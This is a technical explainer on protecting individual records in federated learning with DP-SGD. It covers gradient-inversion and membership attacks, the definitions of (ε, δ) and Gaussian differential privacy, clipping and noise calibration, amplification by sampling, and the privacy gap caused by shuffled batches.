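# Adding Gaussian noise to local gradients in federated learning to protect individual records

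## What local training reveals about a record, and what differential privacy promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without copying the data to a central place. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A server sends each client the current model, and the client improves it on its own records and sends back only the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, using phone keyboards and photo collections as examples. Heikkilä (2024), in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, describes the two settings the field now distinguishes. Cross-device training involves thousands or millions of clients with little data each, and cross-silo training involves perhaps a dozen organisations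 with much more.

The records never leave the client, but the client computes its message from them, and a reader of the message can sometimes work back to a single record. In one common defence, the client limits how much any one record can change the model at each training step, and adds fresh random noise from a Gaussian (normal) distribution before updating the model. This gives each record a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, that holds against every attack on the messages, including attacks not yet invented.

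### One round of training

The model's parameters, w, are a list of numbers, and a neural network may have millions of them. The loss of a record measures how badly the model predicts it. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so moving w a small step in the opposite direction improves the prediction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats such steps, each computed from a batch of records.

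In federated SGD, each client computes one gradient per round. Client i, which holds m_i records, receives the model w, computes the average gradient g_i over its records and sends g_i to the server. The server averages the gradients, weighting each by m_i, and moves the model by −η times that average, where η is the learning rate. McMahan and colleagues point out that the new shared model is the same if each client takes the step itself and returns w − ηg_i, and the server averages the returned models with the same weights.

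A client's updated model and its gradient carry the same information. A server that knows the learning rate η can subtract the model it sent out from the updated model and divide by −η to get the client's exact gradient. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, recovered gradients this way from clients training the last layer of a sketch classifier.

Federated averaging differs only in that the client takes several steps before it replies. Starting from the received model w₀, the client takes τ steps, each on a newly drawn batch, and sends back either w_τ or the difference between w_τ and w₀. τ depends on the batch size B and the number of passes over the local data. In one experiment, McMahan and colleagues used 600 records, batches of 50 and 20 passes, which makes 20 × 600/50 = 240 steps. They trained two digit classifiers this way on different records and averaged the parameters.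 The average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier when both had started from the same model, but a much higher loss when they had started from different random models. This is why the server sends every client the same starting model in each round.

The reason for the extra local steps is the cost of communication. McMahan and colleagues reckoned with upload speeds of a megabyte per second or less, and federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised SGD in their experiments. The extra steps also change the message. With plain gradient steps it becomes

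w₀ − w_τ = η · [g(w₀) + g(w₁) + … + g(w_{τ−1})],

where g(w_j) is the batch gradient at the model w_j. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, describe what is left for the server to see: the two ends of a path, and the sum of the gradients along it, but none of the models in between. It can no longer obtain any single gradient by dividing by η.

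McMahan and colleagues correctly argued that an update can never contain more information than the records used to compute it, and will generally contain much less. But this does not limit what an update reveals about one particular record. A footnote in the same paper gives an example in which the model's inputs are word counts and the client sends the total gradient over its data. The nonzero entries then show exactly which words the user has typed.

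### Recovering a record by division

Gradients can also leak records that don't consist of word counts. Many networks contain a fully connected (linear) layer with a bias, which turns an input x into outputs z = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of biases, one for each output. *R-GAP* (2020) restates a 2018 theorem by Phong and colleagues that the gradients of W and b together determine x when the batch is a single record.

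The derivation needs only the chain rule. Output j of the layer is z_j = W_j1·x_1 + W_j2·x_2 + … + b_j, and c_j is the rate at which the loss changes with z_j.

- Raising the bias b_j by a small amount raises z_j by the same amount, so the gradient for b_j is c_j.
- Raising the weight W_jk by a small amount raises z_j by x_k times as much, so the gradient for W_jk is c_j·x_k.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels c_j and leaves x_k. If a picture has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and c_j is −0.4, the client's message contains the weight gradients −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 and the bias gradient −0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by −0.4 recovers the three pixel values.

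The attacker needs only one output with a nonzero c_j, and does not need to know the record's label or the layers that follow. After a single plain gradient step, the attacker does not need the learning rate either, because η multiplies both gradients and cancels in the division. If the linear layer comes first in the network, x is the record itself; if it comes later, x is the network's internal representation of the record. Leaving out the bias prevents the division, but *R-GAP* gives a reconstruction method that works without a bias.

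### Larger batches, and the question of membership

When a batch has more than one record, their contributions add up before the division. *ARES* (2026) derives that the ratio is then a weighted average of the inputs, where each record's weight depends on its own c_j. Some weights can be negative, so the mixture may not resemble a picture.

Averaging gradients over a batch can still expose individual records. Many networks pass z through a function that sets negative values to zero, so a record whose z_j is negative contributes nothing to the gradients of output j. If only one record in the batch activates an output, the division returns that record exactly. The attacker can then compute the recovered record's share of the gradient, subtract it and look for the next isolated record. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar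 Meybodi (2026) tested this method on a small, freshly initialised network with a fully connected first layer. They recovered about 95% of the images in batches of 128 but only 17.5% in batches of 256.

Other reconstruction attacks search for the record. The attacker starts from random pixels, computes the update they would have produced, and adjusts the pixels until that update matches the one the client sent. Ghosh and Bhattacharya reconstructed recognisable images this way even after 250 local steps, again with small networks. By contrast, in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) judge this kind of reconstruction improbable for modern image classifiers and object detectors, even with one record per batch, if the server follows the protocol and has no learned model of the clients' data. They leave open whether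 this holds for other kinds of data.

The uncertainty has practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the project went no further.

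An update can reveal information about the records even if no image can be reconstructed from it. In a classifier's last layer, the bias gradient for a class is an average over the batch. Each record contributes the predicted probability of that class, minus one if the record belongs to it. As Perifanis and Pavlidis note, this average can be negative only if some record in the batch has that label, which in a hospital may be a diagnosis.

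Membership inference attacks try only to determine whether the client trained on a particular record. The attacker already has the candidate record, so they can compute the gradient it would have contributed and check whether the update is shifted in that direction. A larger batch makes the shift smaller but doesn't remove it. These attacks matter when membership in the dataset is itself secret, as in a register of patients with one disease. Choosing batches at random doesn't provide enough protection. Pautrel, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) observe in *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* that once the batch is drawn, its records still determine the update exactly. Protecting the records therefore requires randomness in something other than their selection.

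### Adjacent datasets and (ε, δ)

Differential privacy is defined by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Such datasets are called adjacent, and the literature has two conventions for what "differ" means.

- Under add/remove, D′ is D with one record more or one record fewer. Heikkilä uses this convention in his experiments, as do Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FedLAP-DP*.
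- Under substitution, D′ has a different record in place of one in D, and the two datasets have the same size. Pautrel and colleagues use this one.

In federated learning, D is the combined data of all clients, and the change affects only one client's dataset.

Let A be a randomised procedure, such as a whole training run with noise. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair D and D′ and every set E of possible outputs,

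Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adjacency is symmetric, so the inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. If δ were zero, one record could make an observer at most e^ε times as likely to draw any given conclusion from the output. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, about 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8.

*Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) roughly describes δ as the small probability that the factor e^ε does not hold. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 records and δ = 0.00001, it would expose one person's record on average. δ should therefore be well below one over the number of records.

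Interpreting ε requires knowing whether neighboring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, or by substituting one. Substitution amounts to removing one record and adding another, so applying the differential privacy inequality twice shows that a procedure with (ε, δ) under add/remove has at worst (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under substitution.

A differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as the output. Pautrel and colleagues count the entire transcript of training: the shared model in every round, the list of clients that took part, each message those clients sent, and the final model. A guarantee for the transcript limits what an observer can learn from all the messages together, so it is much stronger than a guarantee for any single message.

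### Sensitivity, Gaussian noise and post-processing

Suppose a client wants to release a list of numbers v(D), such as the sum of its records' gradients. The sensitivity of v, written Δ, is the greatest Euclidean distance between v(D) and v(D′) over all adjacent datasets D and D′. It is the most that one record can change the result, considering every record that could exist and not only those in the dataset. Raw gradients generally have no maximum length, so one unusual record could change the sum enormously. Private training therefore first clips each record's gradient to a fixed maximum length.

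The Gaussian mechanism releases v(D) + ξ, where each entry of ξ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An observer trying to tell D from D′ must decide whether the output came from a distribution centred on v(D) or one centred on v(D′). Because the noise has the same distribution in every direction, only the output's position along the line through the two centres helps. That position is a single number drawn from one of two normal distributions with standard deviation σ, whose means are at most Δ apart, or Δ/σ standard deviations.

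This ratio is the whole privacy calculation for a single release. The number of parameters does not appear in it: a model with a million parameters and one with ten have the same guarantee if Δ and σ are the same. (The accuracy of the two models is another matter, since every parameter receives its own noise.)

A classical formula for converting Δ/σ into a pair (ε, δ) sets σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, but its proof covers only ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* aims to correct the formula's long misuse in the literature.

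If A is differentially private, then any computation on its output that does not use the data again is also differentially private, with the same parameters. This property, called post-processing, holds because the computation treats an output the same way whichever dataset produced it. After a client adds noise to a gradient, it can multiply the result by a learning rate, feed it into a momentum term or add it to the model, and the server can average the models it receives, all without weakening the guarantee. Each local step, however, uses the records again and so adds to the privacy loss.

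### μ as a limit on a test

The two bell curves lead to a more direct statement of the guarantee, which Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su developed in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). They define privacy as the difficulty of a statistical test. An attacker sees the output and must decide whether the training data were D or D′, that is, whether a certain record was used. The attacker can raise a false alarm by declaring an absent record present, or can miss a record that was there. Fewer false alarms mean more misses, and a trade-off function gives the smallest miss rate that any test can reach at each false-alarm rate α.

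A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private, or μ-GDP, if this test is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1. Every test with false-alarm rate α then has a miss rate of at least

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. By the argument above, the Gaussian mechanism is μ-GDP with μ = Δ/σ.

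Take μ = 0.5 and let the attacker accept false alarms in 5% of cases. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645; subtracting 0.5 gives 1.145; and Φ(1.145) is 0.874. The attacker misses the record at least 87.4% of the time and so detects it at most 12.6% of the time. Guessing blindly at the same false-alarm rate would already detect it 5% of the time. The same calculation for other values gives these limits:

| μ | Highest detection rate at 5% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms |
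|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 26% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |

These limits hold even for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and has unlimited computing power. They limit the accuracy of the attacker's test, but the attacker's final certainty also depends on how likely membership was beforehand. At μ = 0.5 and a 5% false alarm rate, up to 72% of the alarms would be right if half of the candidates were members, and up to about 2.5% if one in a hundred was.

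A μ-GDP guarantee is equivalent to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Pautrel and colleagues give the conversion, which they take from Dong, Roth and Su:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 0.5, the curve passes through ε = 1 at δ ≈ 0.007 and ε = 2 at δ ≈ 0.000009. Both pairs describe the same mechanism, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might think one method was twice as private as the other.

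Each pair on its own also understates the protection. Someone who knew only the pair for ε = 2 could conclude only that the detection rate stays below about 37% at a 5% false alarm rate, nearly three times the true limit. This is the reason to report μ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that μ is the most accurate short summary for SGD with Gaussian noise, but concedes that it suits some other mechanisms less well, such as those with Laplace noise.

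### One record or one client

The definitions don't specify what a "record" is, and the guarantee's meaning depends on that choice. Record-level differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one training example of one client. Client-level differential privacy, which many papers call user-level, compares datasets that differ by all of one client's data.

Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, explain the difference between record-level and client-level protection with hospitals and phones. A hospital holds the records of many patients, and each patient's record needs protection. Hiding the hospital's whole dataset would be a poor fit because its participation is often public, and the noise would have to mask the combined influence of thousands of people, which is what the hospital joined to contribute. A phone usually belongs to one person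 and contains thousands of messages. Protecting one message at a time would do little to hide that person's habits, health or friends, so client-level protection is the natural choice for phones.

Record-level protection extends to people with several records, but it weakens quickly as the number of records grows. A procedure that is μ-GDP for one record is only kμ-GDP for a group of k records. If a dataset has 0.5-GDP per scan, a patient with ten scans has only 5-GDP, which permits a detection rate above 99.9% at a 5% false alarm rate. This rate is an upper bound, and a real attack may detect far less often. To make a promise to patients, a hospital should still count all of a patient's scans as one record or limit how many scans each patient contributes. The same problem arises across clients when a patient has been treated at two hospitals, because record-level analyses usually assume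 that every record belongs to exactly one client.

### Who may be watching

A guarantee also needs an observer, and three kinds of observer matter in federated learning.

- The server sees the most. The usual assumption is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn about records from every message it receives. Some attacks assume a malicious server that alters the model before sending it out, in order to make records easier to isolate.
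- Other clients receive the shared model in each round. If there are only two clients and the server averages their models with equal weights, either client can double the average, subtract its own model and obtain the other's exactly. With more clients it obtains only a mixture of the rest. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) studies a client that also sends harmful updates to help its own reconstruction, and finds that fewer participants make the attack easier.
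- Outsiders see only the final model, or perhaps only its predictions.

Lowy and Razaviyayn sort the versions of differential privacy by whom a person has to trust. In local differential privacy, the strictest version, a patient trusts nobody and would have to randomise a test result before showing it to the doctor. At the other end, in central differential privacy, the patient trusts the hospital, the server and all the other hospitals, and the guarantee covers only outsiders who see the final model. They propose a version in between, in which patients trust their own hospital with the raw record, but everything the hospital sends out must be differentially private at the level of single records.

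Noise at every local step fits this middle position because the client adds it before sending anything to the server. If the messages to the server are private, post-processing extends the guarantee to the shared models that other clients receive and to the final model that outsiders see. A server that adds noise only after averaging can protect the final model against outsiders, but it still receives each client's exact update unless a cryptographic protocol such as secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

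## One noisy local step

A client that trains privately takes the same local steps as in federated averaging, except that it limits the length of each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of these gradients. This version of stochastic gradient descent is called DP-SGD.

Before training, the client fixes a batch size B, a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier z and a learning rate η. At step j, it holds the model w_j and its m records and does the following:

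1. It draws a batch at random. In the standard version, each record enters the batch with probability q = B/m, independently of all the others, so B is only the average size. This is called Poisson sampling.
2. It computes the gradient g(x) of the loss separately for each record x in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the length ‖g(x)‖ exceeds C, the client multiplies g(x) by C/‖g(x)‖; otherwise it leaves g(x) alone. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
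4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds to each entry of the sum an independent normal draw with standard deviation zC, and divides by B. Averaging first and then adding noise with standard deviation zC/B gives the same result, the noisy gradient g̃_j.
5. It updates the model: w_{j+1} = w_j − η·g̃_j.

After τ steps the client sends w_τ, or its difference from w₀, to the server. The batches, the individual gradients and the sums without noise never leave the client. The client must draw fresh noise at every step, because an observer who saw two gradients with the same noise could subtract them and get the exact difference between the original gradients.

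*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this form of the algorithm as a modification of earlier noisy SGD. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) lists 2014 work by Bassily and others among the algorithm's forerunners. The earlier methods worked well for convex models with few parameters. For neural networks, the first attempt needed values of ε in the hundreds or thousands, according to *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (Lee and Kifer, 2020), which credits Abadi and colleagues with first reaching reasonable accuracy with ε of 10 or less. Much of that improvement came from a better way of adding up the privacy loss over many steps, which the next section explains.

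### Why the client clips every record before averaging

Raw gradients have no maximum length. Lee and Kifer point out that a worst-case record could change a neural network's gradient enough to overflow the computer's number format, and that noise large enough to mask such a change would make the result useless. Scaling the inputs, for instance mapping pixel values to between 0 and 1, does not help because the network's millions of weights can still produce an enormous gradient.

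Clipping the batch average would limit its length, but it would not limit the influence of one record in the way that privacy requires. Suppose C = 1 and 99 of 100 records have gradients of length 1 that point east, while the last has a gradient of length 10,000 that also points east. Replacing the last record with one whose gradient is equally long but points west would reverse the clipped average, moving it by 2. With clipping before averaging, the same substitution moves the average by only 0.02, so the client needs a hundredth of the noise. Ordinary training code often clips gradients to keep training stable, but Abadi and colleagues note that clipping after averaging is usually enough for that purpose. A client therefore cannot assume that its existing software's clipping option provides any privacy.

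Computing each record's gradient separately is slow because graphics processors get their speed from handling a whole batch together, which returns only the summed gradient. Lee and Kifer report slowdowns of up to two orders of magnitude when software loops over the records instead. They avoid the loop by using the fact that clipping only multiplies each gradient by a number. They obtain the gradient lengths from intermediate results of the ordinary computation, weight each record's loss by min(1, C/‖g(x)‖), and compute the gradient of the weighted sum. This gives exactly the sum of the clipped gradients, and it was 54 to 94 times faster than looping on batches of 128.

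Another shortcut, clipping gradients in groups, changes the guarantee. TensorFlow Privacy, an open-source library that McMahan and colleagues describe in the 2018 paper, can average the gradients of a "microbatch" of perhaps ten records and clip only that average. Clipping then limits the contribution of each microbatch instead of each record. By the argument about east and west, one added record can reverse the direction of its microbatch's clipped gradient, so the sum can move by 2C even under the add/remove convention. The client also has to divide by the number of microbatches, which is smaller than the number of records, so the noise in the average grows.

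### One step in numbers

The sensitivity is the most that the sum of clipped gradients can change between two batches that differ in one record. When we subtract one sum from the other, the gradients of the shared records cancel.

Under add/remove, the two gradient sums differ by one gradient, whose length is at most C. Under substitution, they differ by the old record's gradient minus the new one's. The length of this difference is at most 2C, reached when both gradients have length C and point in opposite directions. Dividing these bounds by B gives the sensitivity of the average. Pautrel and colleagues, who use substitution, obtain μ = 2C/(B·σ) for one step on a given batch, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the average.

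With C = 1, B = 100 and z = 4, the calculation looks like this:

| | Add/remove | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one record can move the sum | C = 1 | 2C = 2 |
| Most that one record can move the average | C/B = 0.01 | 2C/B = 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the noise on the average | zC/B = 0.04 | zC/B = 0.04 |
| μ for the step | 1/z = 0.25 | 2/z = 0.5 |

Under substitution the step is therefore 0.5-GDP, which limits detection to 12.6% at a 5% false alarm rate, as calculated earlier. Under add/remove the limit is 8.2%. Both columns describe the same computation with the same noise, and differ only in whether the attacker is trying to detect that a record was replaced or that one was added or removed.

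C and B cancel out of μ. Doubling the clipping threshold C doubles both a record's influence and the noise, so for a given z, C affects accuracy but not the privacy guarantee. A larger batch also leaves μ unchanged, but it reduces the noise on the average gradient in proportion to 1/B.

Papers differ in where they put the factor of 2. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) adds noise with standard deviation 2Cσ to the sum because it assumes batches of a fixed size, where a record can only be added by replacing another. Its σ = 4 corresponds to z = 8 here. The factor disappears when each record enters the batch independently, since a batch can then gain a record without losing another.

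Under independent sampling, the client must divide by the fixed number B, not by the number of records drawn. Otherwise, an extra record would also change the weight of every other gradient and the scale of the noise, and the table above would no longer hold. The actual batch size also reveals information about the data. McMahan and colleagues warn that a client must not release it without protection if the privacy accounting relies on a secret batch. The client can hide the size by padding the batch with empty records, an approach that *Counting on Dummies* (2026) analyses.

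### Why the noise is Gaussian and the same in every direction

Gaussian noise suits clipping because it requires a limit only on a gradient's Euclidean length, which clipping provides. Laplace noise, the classical alternative, must be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all entries. In a model with a million parameters, a gradient of length 1 can have a sum of absolute entries as large as 1,000, so each parameter would need noise on that scale. *Sotto Voce* (2022), which applies DP-SGD to federated speech recognition, gives another reason to use Gaussian noise: the total privacy loss over many steps can be bounded more tightly.

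The client adds the same amount of noise in every direction because a record's gradient may point anywhere. If the noise were weaker along one direction, the worst-case record would have a gradient along that direction, and the guarantee for all records would be only as strong as that record's protection. Extra noise in other directions would reduce accuracy without strengthening the guarantee.

The model receives equally strong noise in every direction, but only the noise along one line hinders the attacker's test. With a standard deviation of 0.04 per entry and a million parameters, the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.04 × √1,000,000 = 40, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Training can still make progress because the noise of successive steps points in unrelated directions and partly cancels.

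The client may use unequal noise if it clips unequally to match. Layers of a network often have gradients of very different sizes, and Abadi and colleagues allow each layer its own threshold and noise scale. McMahan and colleagues show how to account for this. They divide each group of parameters by the standard deviation of its noise, which turns the whole step into a single release with noise of 1 in every direction. If group g has threshold S_g and noise σ_g on its sum, the step has the noise multiplier

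z = 1/√(Σ_g (S_g/σ_g)²).

Suppose one layer has threshold 1 and noise 5.66, and another has threshold 10 and noise 56.6. Each ratio of threshold to noise is 0.177, the root of the sum of their squares is 0.25, and z is again 4. Splitting the network into two groups means that each layer needs √2 times the noise it would need alone with the same threshold. However, the layer with small gradients does not receive noise scaled for the layer with large ones.

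### Why a secret batch strengthens the guarantee

The value μ = 0.5 applies if the attacker knows that the record, if it was in the dataset, was also in the batch. In practice the client draws the batch in secret, and most steps do not use the record. This adds protection, which is called privacy amplification by sampling.

Suppose the client holds 10,000 records and draws batches of 100, so q = 0.01. In 99% of cases the record is not in the batch and cannot affect the output, so the attacker's test raises an alarm only at its false alarm rate of 5%. In the remaining 1%, the test succeeds at most 12.6% of the time. The detection rate is therefore at most 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 12.6%, or about 5.08%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. Pautrel and colleagues use the general form of this result, which Dong, Roth and Su proved for batches of a fixed size under substitution. When ε is small,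 a step that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in the batch is roughly (qε, qδ)-differentially private for the whole dataset.

Amplification keeps the total privacy loss manageable over long training runs, in which a client may take thousands of steps. Clients with few records are harder to protect because they get less amplification. A client with 500 records and the same batch size has q = 0.2, so each of its records is at risk in one step out of five on average.

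All of this depends on keeping secret which records are in each batch. An attacker who learned this could ignore the steps that did not use the target and attack the steps that did at the full μ = 0.5. The batch never leaves the client, so the server does not learn which records are in it.

In many systems the server also picks a random subset of clients in each round. Pautrel and colleagues explain that this gives no privacy amplification when the server is the observer, because the server draws the participants itself and knows exactly in which rounds a given client's records could have mattered. Their guarantee therefore covers the case in which the server chooses the same client every time. They object on this ground to PriRFed, an earlier method for the same setting, whose privacy accounting includes amplification from client sampling even though the server sees who takes part. Including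 it could be legitimate against an outsider who sees only the final model and does not know who took part.

### Momentum, Adam and other optimisers

Few people train neural networks with the plain update in line 5. Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, s_{j+1} = β·s_j + g̃_j with β below 1, and moves the model by −η·s_{j+1}. Adam, probably the most widely used optimiser, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its squared entries and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter.

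Neither weakens the privacy guarantee, provided that it uses only the noisy gradients. The running totals start from values that do not depend on the data, and every later value is computed from g̃_0, g̃_1 and so on, so the post-processing rule applies. Pautrel and colleagues let each client choose its own optimiser under this condition, and even project the model onto a curved surface after every step, without changing the guarantee.

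The same optimiser becomes unsafe if part of it uses the raw gradients. For example, if a variant of Adam computed its averages of squared gradients before the noise was added, its step sizes would leak information about individual records.

Variance-reduction methods periodically compute the gradient over the client's entire dataset and use it to reduce the variance of the batch gradients in between. The privacy accounting for the batches does not cover this second use of the data, so Pautrel and colleagues exclude such methods from their guarantee. A client could still use one, but it would have to clip the full gradient, add noise to it, and account for its privacy loss separately. Sampling would not amplify privacy for that gradient because it uses every record.

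### Batch normalisation and tuned thresholds

The sensitivity calculation assumed that changing one record leaves the other gradients unchanged. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, violates this assumption. It rescales the network's internal values for each record using the batch's mean and variance, so every record's gradient depends on all the other records. Substituting one record can then change all B gradients. Each still has length at most C, but their average can move by as much as 2C instead of 2C/B. With the numbers used above, the worst-case bound would rise from 0.5-GDP to 50-GDP, which gives no meaningful protection.

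Batch normalisation also stores running averages of the means and variances, and the client would send these along with the model. McMahan and colleagues treat them as a separate quantity that needs its own clipping, noise and privacy accounting. This protects the stored averages, but each record's gradient still depends on the other records in the batch. Layers that normalise each record using only its own values avoid both problems.

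The threshold C can also leak information. If a client sets C to the median gradient length in the current batch, one record can shift C, and with it the length of every clipped gradient and the scale of the noise. C also depends on the records, though less directly, if the client runs several trial trainings on the private data and keeps the value that works best. McMahan and colleagues state that the client must account for the privacy loss in such cases. A threshold taken from public data or fixed in advance adds no privacy loss. A rule that stops training or lowers the learning rate when the model stops improving on private records can leak information for the same reason as a threshold chosen from them.

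### Shuffled batches

The most common fault is in line 1. Most training software shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size, works through them and shuffles again for the next pass, or epoch, instead of drawing each batch independently. This is faster for datasets that do not fit in memory, and accelerators work best when every batch has the same size. Abadi and colleagues mentioned in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later projects also shuffled but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

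Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the difference can be large. Shuffling into equal batches fixes the number of records, so they could not use add/remove to compare the methods. They used a third convention, zero-out adjacency, which replaces the real record with a blank one whose gradient is zero. For Poisson sampling, this gives the same results as add/remove.

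Over one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶, with a noise multiplier of 0.5, the privacy loss ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.99 for shuffling. Going through the data in a fixed order gives about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no privacy in this case. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

The cause is that shuffled batches depend on one another. Suppose every record except the target has a clipped gradient of −1, and the target's is +1. Every full batch of ordinary records then sums to −B. The target's batch sums to −B + 2, or to −B + 1 if a blank has replaced the target. Either way, the batch stands out because it has one fewer ordinary record. The attacker can therefore find that batch and concentrate on it, which removes the benefit of keeping the target's batch secret. Under Poisson sampling, the batches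 that contain the other records carry no information about which batch contains the target.

The same problem as with shuffling arises when the client draws a new batch of fixed size at every step. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ε is about 1 for Poisson sampling but more than 10 for fixed-size batches. Correct accounting is possible for fixed-size sampling, but it needs its own formulas.

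#### Audits of shuffled training

The comparison by Chua and colleagues concerns a worst case in a simplified model of a single epoch. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap also appears in the settings people use. They ran the mechanism many times with and without a target record, had an attacker guess whether each run included the record, and converted the attacker's error rates into a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence. If the bound exceeds the ε a project claimed, the claim is false.

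They took 101 combinations of noise, batch size and epochs from two earlier projects, one on image classifiers and one on language models. Both had shuffled their data and reported ε as if they had sampled independently. Annamalai and colleagues found a substantial gap in two-thirds of the combinations. These are some of the largest gaps they found for individual datasets:

| Dataset | Noise multiplier | Steps per epoch | Claimed ε | Lower bound from the audit |
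|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 195 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 440 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 11 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The gap is widest when the noise is low and each epoch has many steps, and it almost disappears when the noise is strong and each epoch has only a few large batches.

These figures assume an attacker who controls the gradients of all the records. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real networks with weaker attackers. When the attacker could insert the target's gradient and one more gradient in each of the other batches, the audit found an ε of at least 3.46 for a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1 and batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, it measured only 0.96 and so found no violation. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the estimates stayed below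 the claimed ε in every setting tested. A hospital that shuffled its records has probably not exposed them to an ordinary attacker, but the ε it reported is not a guarantee, because differential privacy has to hold against the strongest attacker.

Poor shuffling increases the privacy loss further. Some data loaders shuffle only within a small buffer, and some programs form the batches first and then shuffle their order. For a claimed ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 0.29 with a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, and at least 1.00 when the program formed the batches first. In GitHub code for training without privacy, they found 290 files that form the batches first and about 10,800 that correctly shuffle the records first. Adding noise to one of those 290 files would leave the batching error in place.

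#### What to do instead

One remedy is to use Poisson sampling, as the formulas assume. Opacus, a PyTorch library, supports it. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a parallel method for very large datasets and extended the evidence against shuffling from one epoch to several. The main obstacle to Poisson sampling is slow random access to data on disk, which a federated client avoids if its records fit in memory.

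Another remedy keeps the convenience of shuffling and still uses each record exactly once per epoch. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024), Chua and colleagues assign each record to a randomly chosen batch, independently of the other records. The batches therefore vary in size, and the target's batch can no longer be inferred from those of the other records. At the same noise multiplier, the trained models were about as accurate as with shuffling, and in practical settings privacy was similar to or better than with Poisson sampling.

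Later work generalises this idea to random allocation, in which each record takes part in k randomly chosen steps out of t. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that random allocation gives slightly better guarantees than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings, for the same noise and average batch size, and provides a faster way to compute them. Che and Xu (2026) show in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that some of the standard Poisson calculations carry over exactly to random allocation, but those that combine the full distribution of the privacy loss over many steps do not. The client therefore needs a privacy accountant made for random allocation.

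According to *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026), deployed implementations still use shuffling, and Che and Xu list its exact privacy loss as an open problem. A client that has to shuffle can use a conservative bound. Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, in which each record takes part in just one step per epoch. The privacy loss over a whole epoch is therefore no more than that of one step without amplification, which for z = 4 is 0.25-GDP under zero-out adjacency.

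## Adding up the privacy loss and choosing the noise scale

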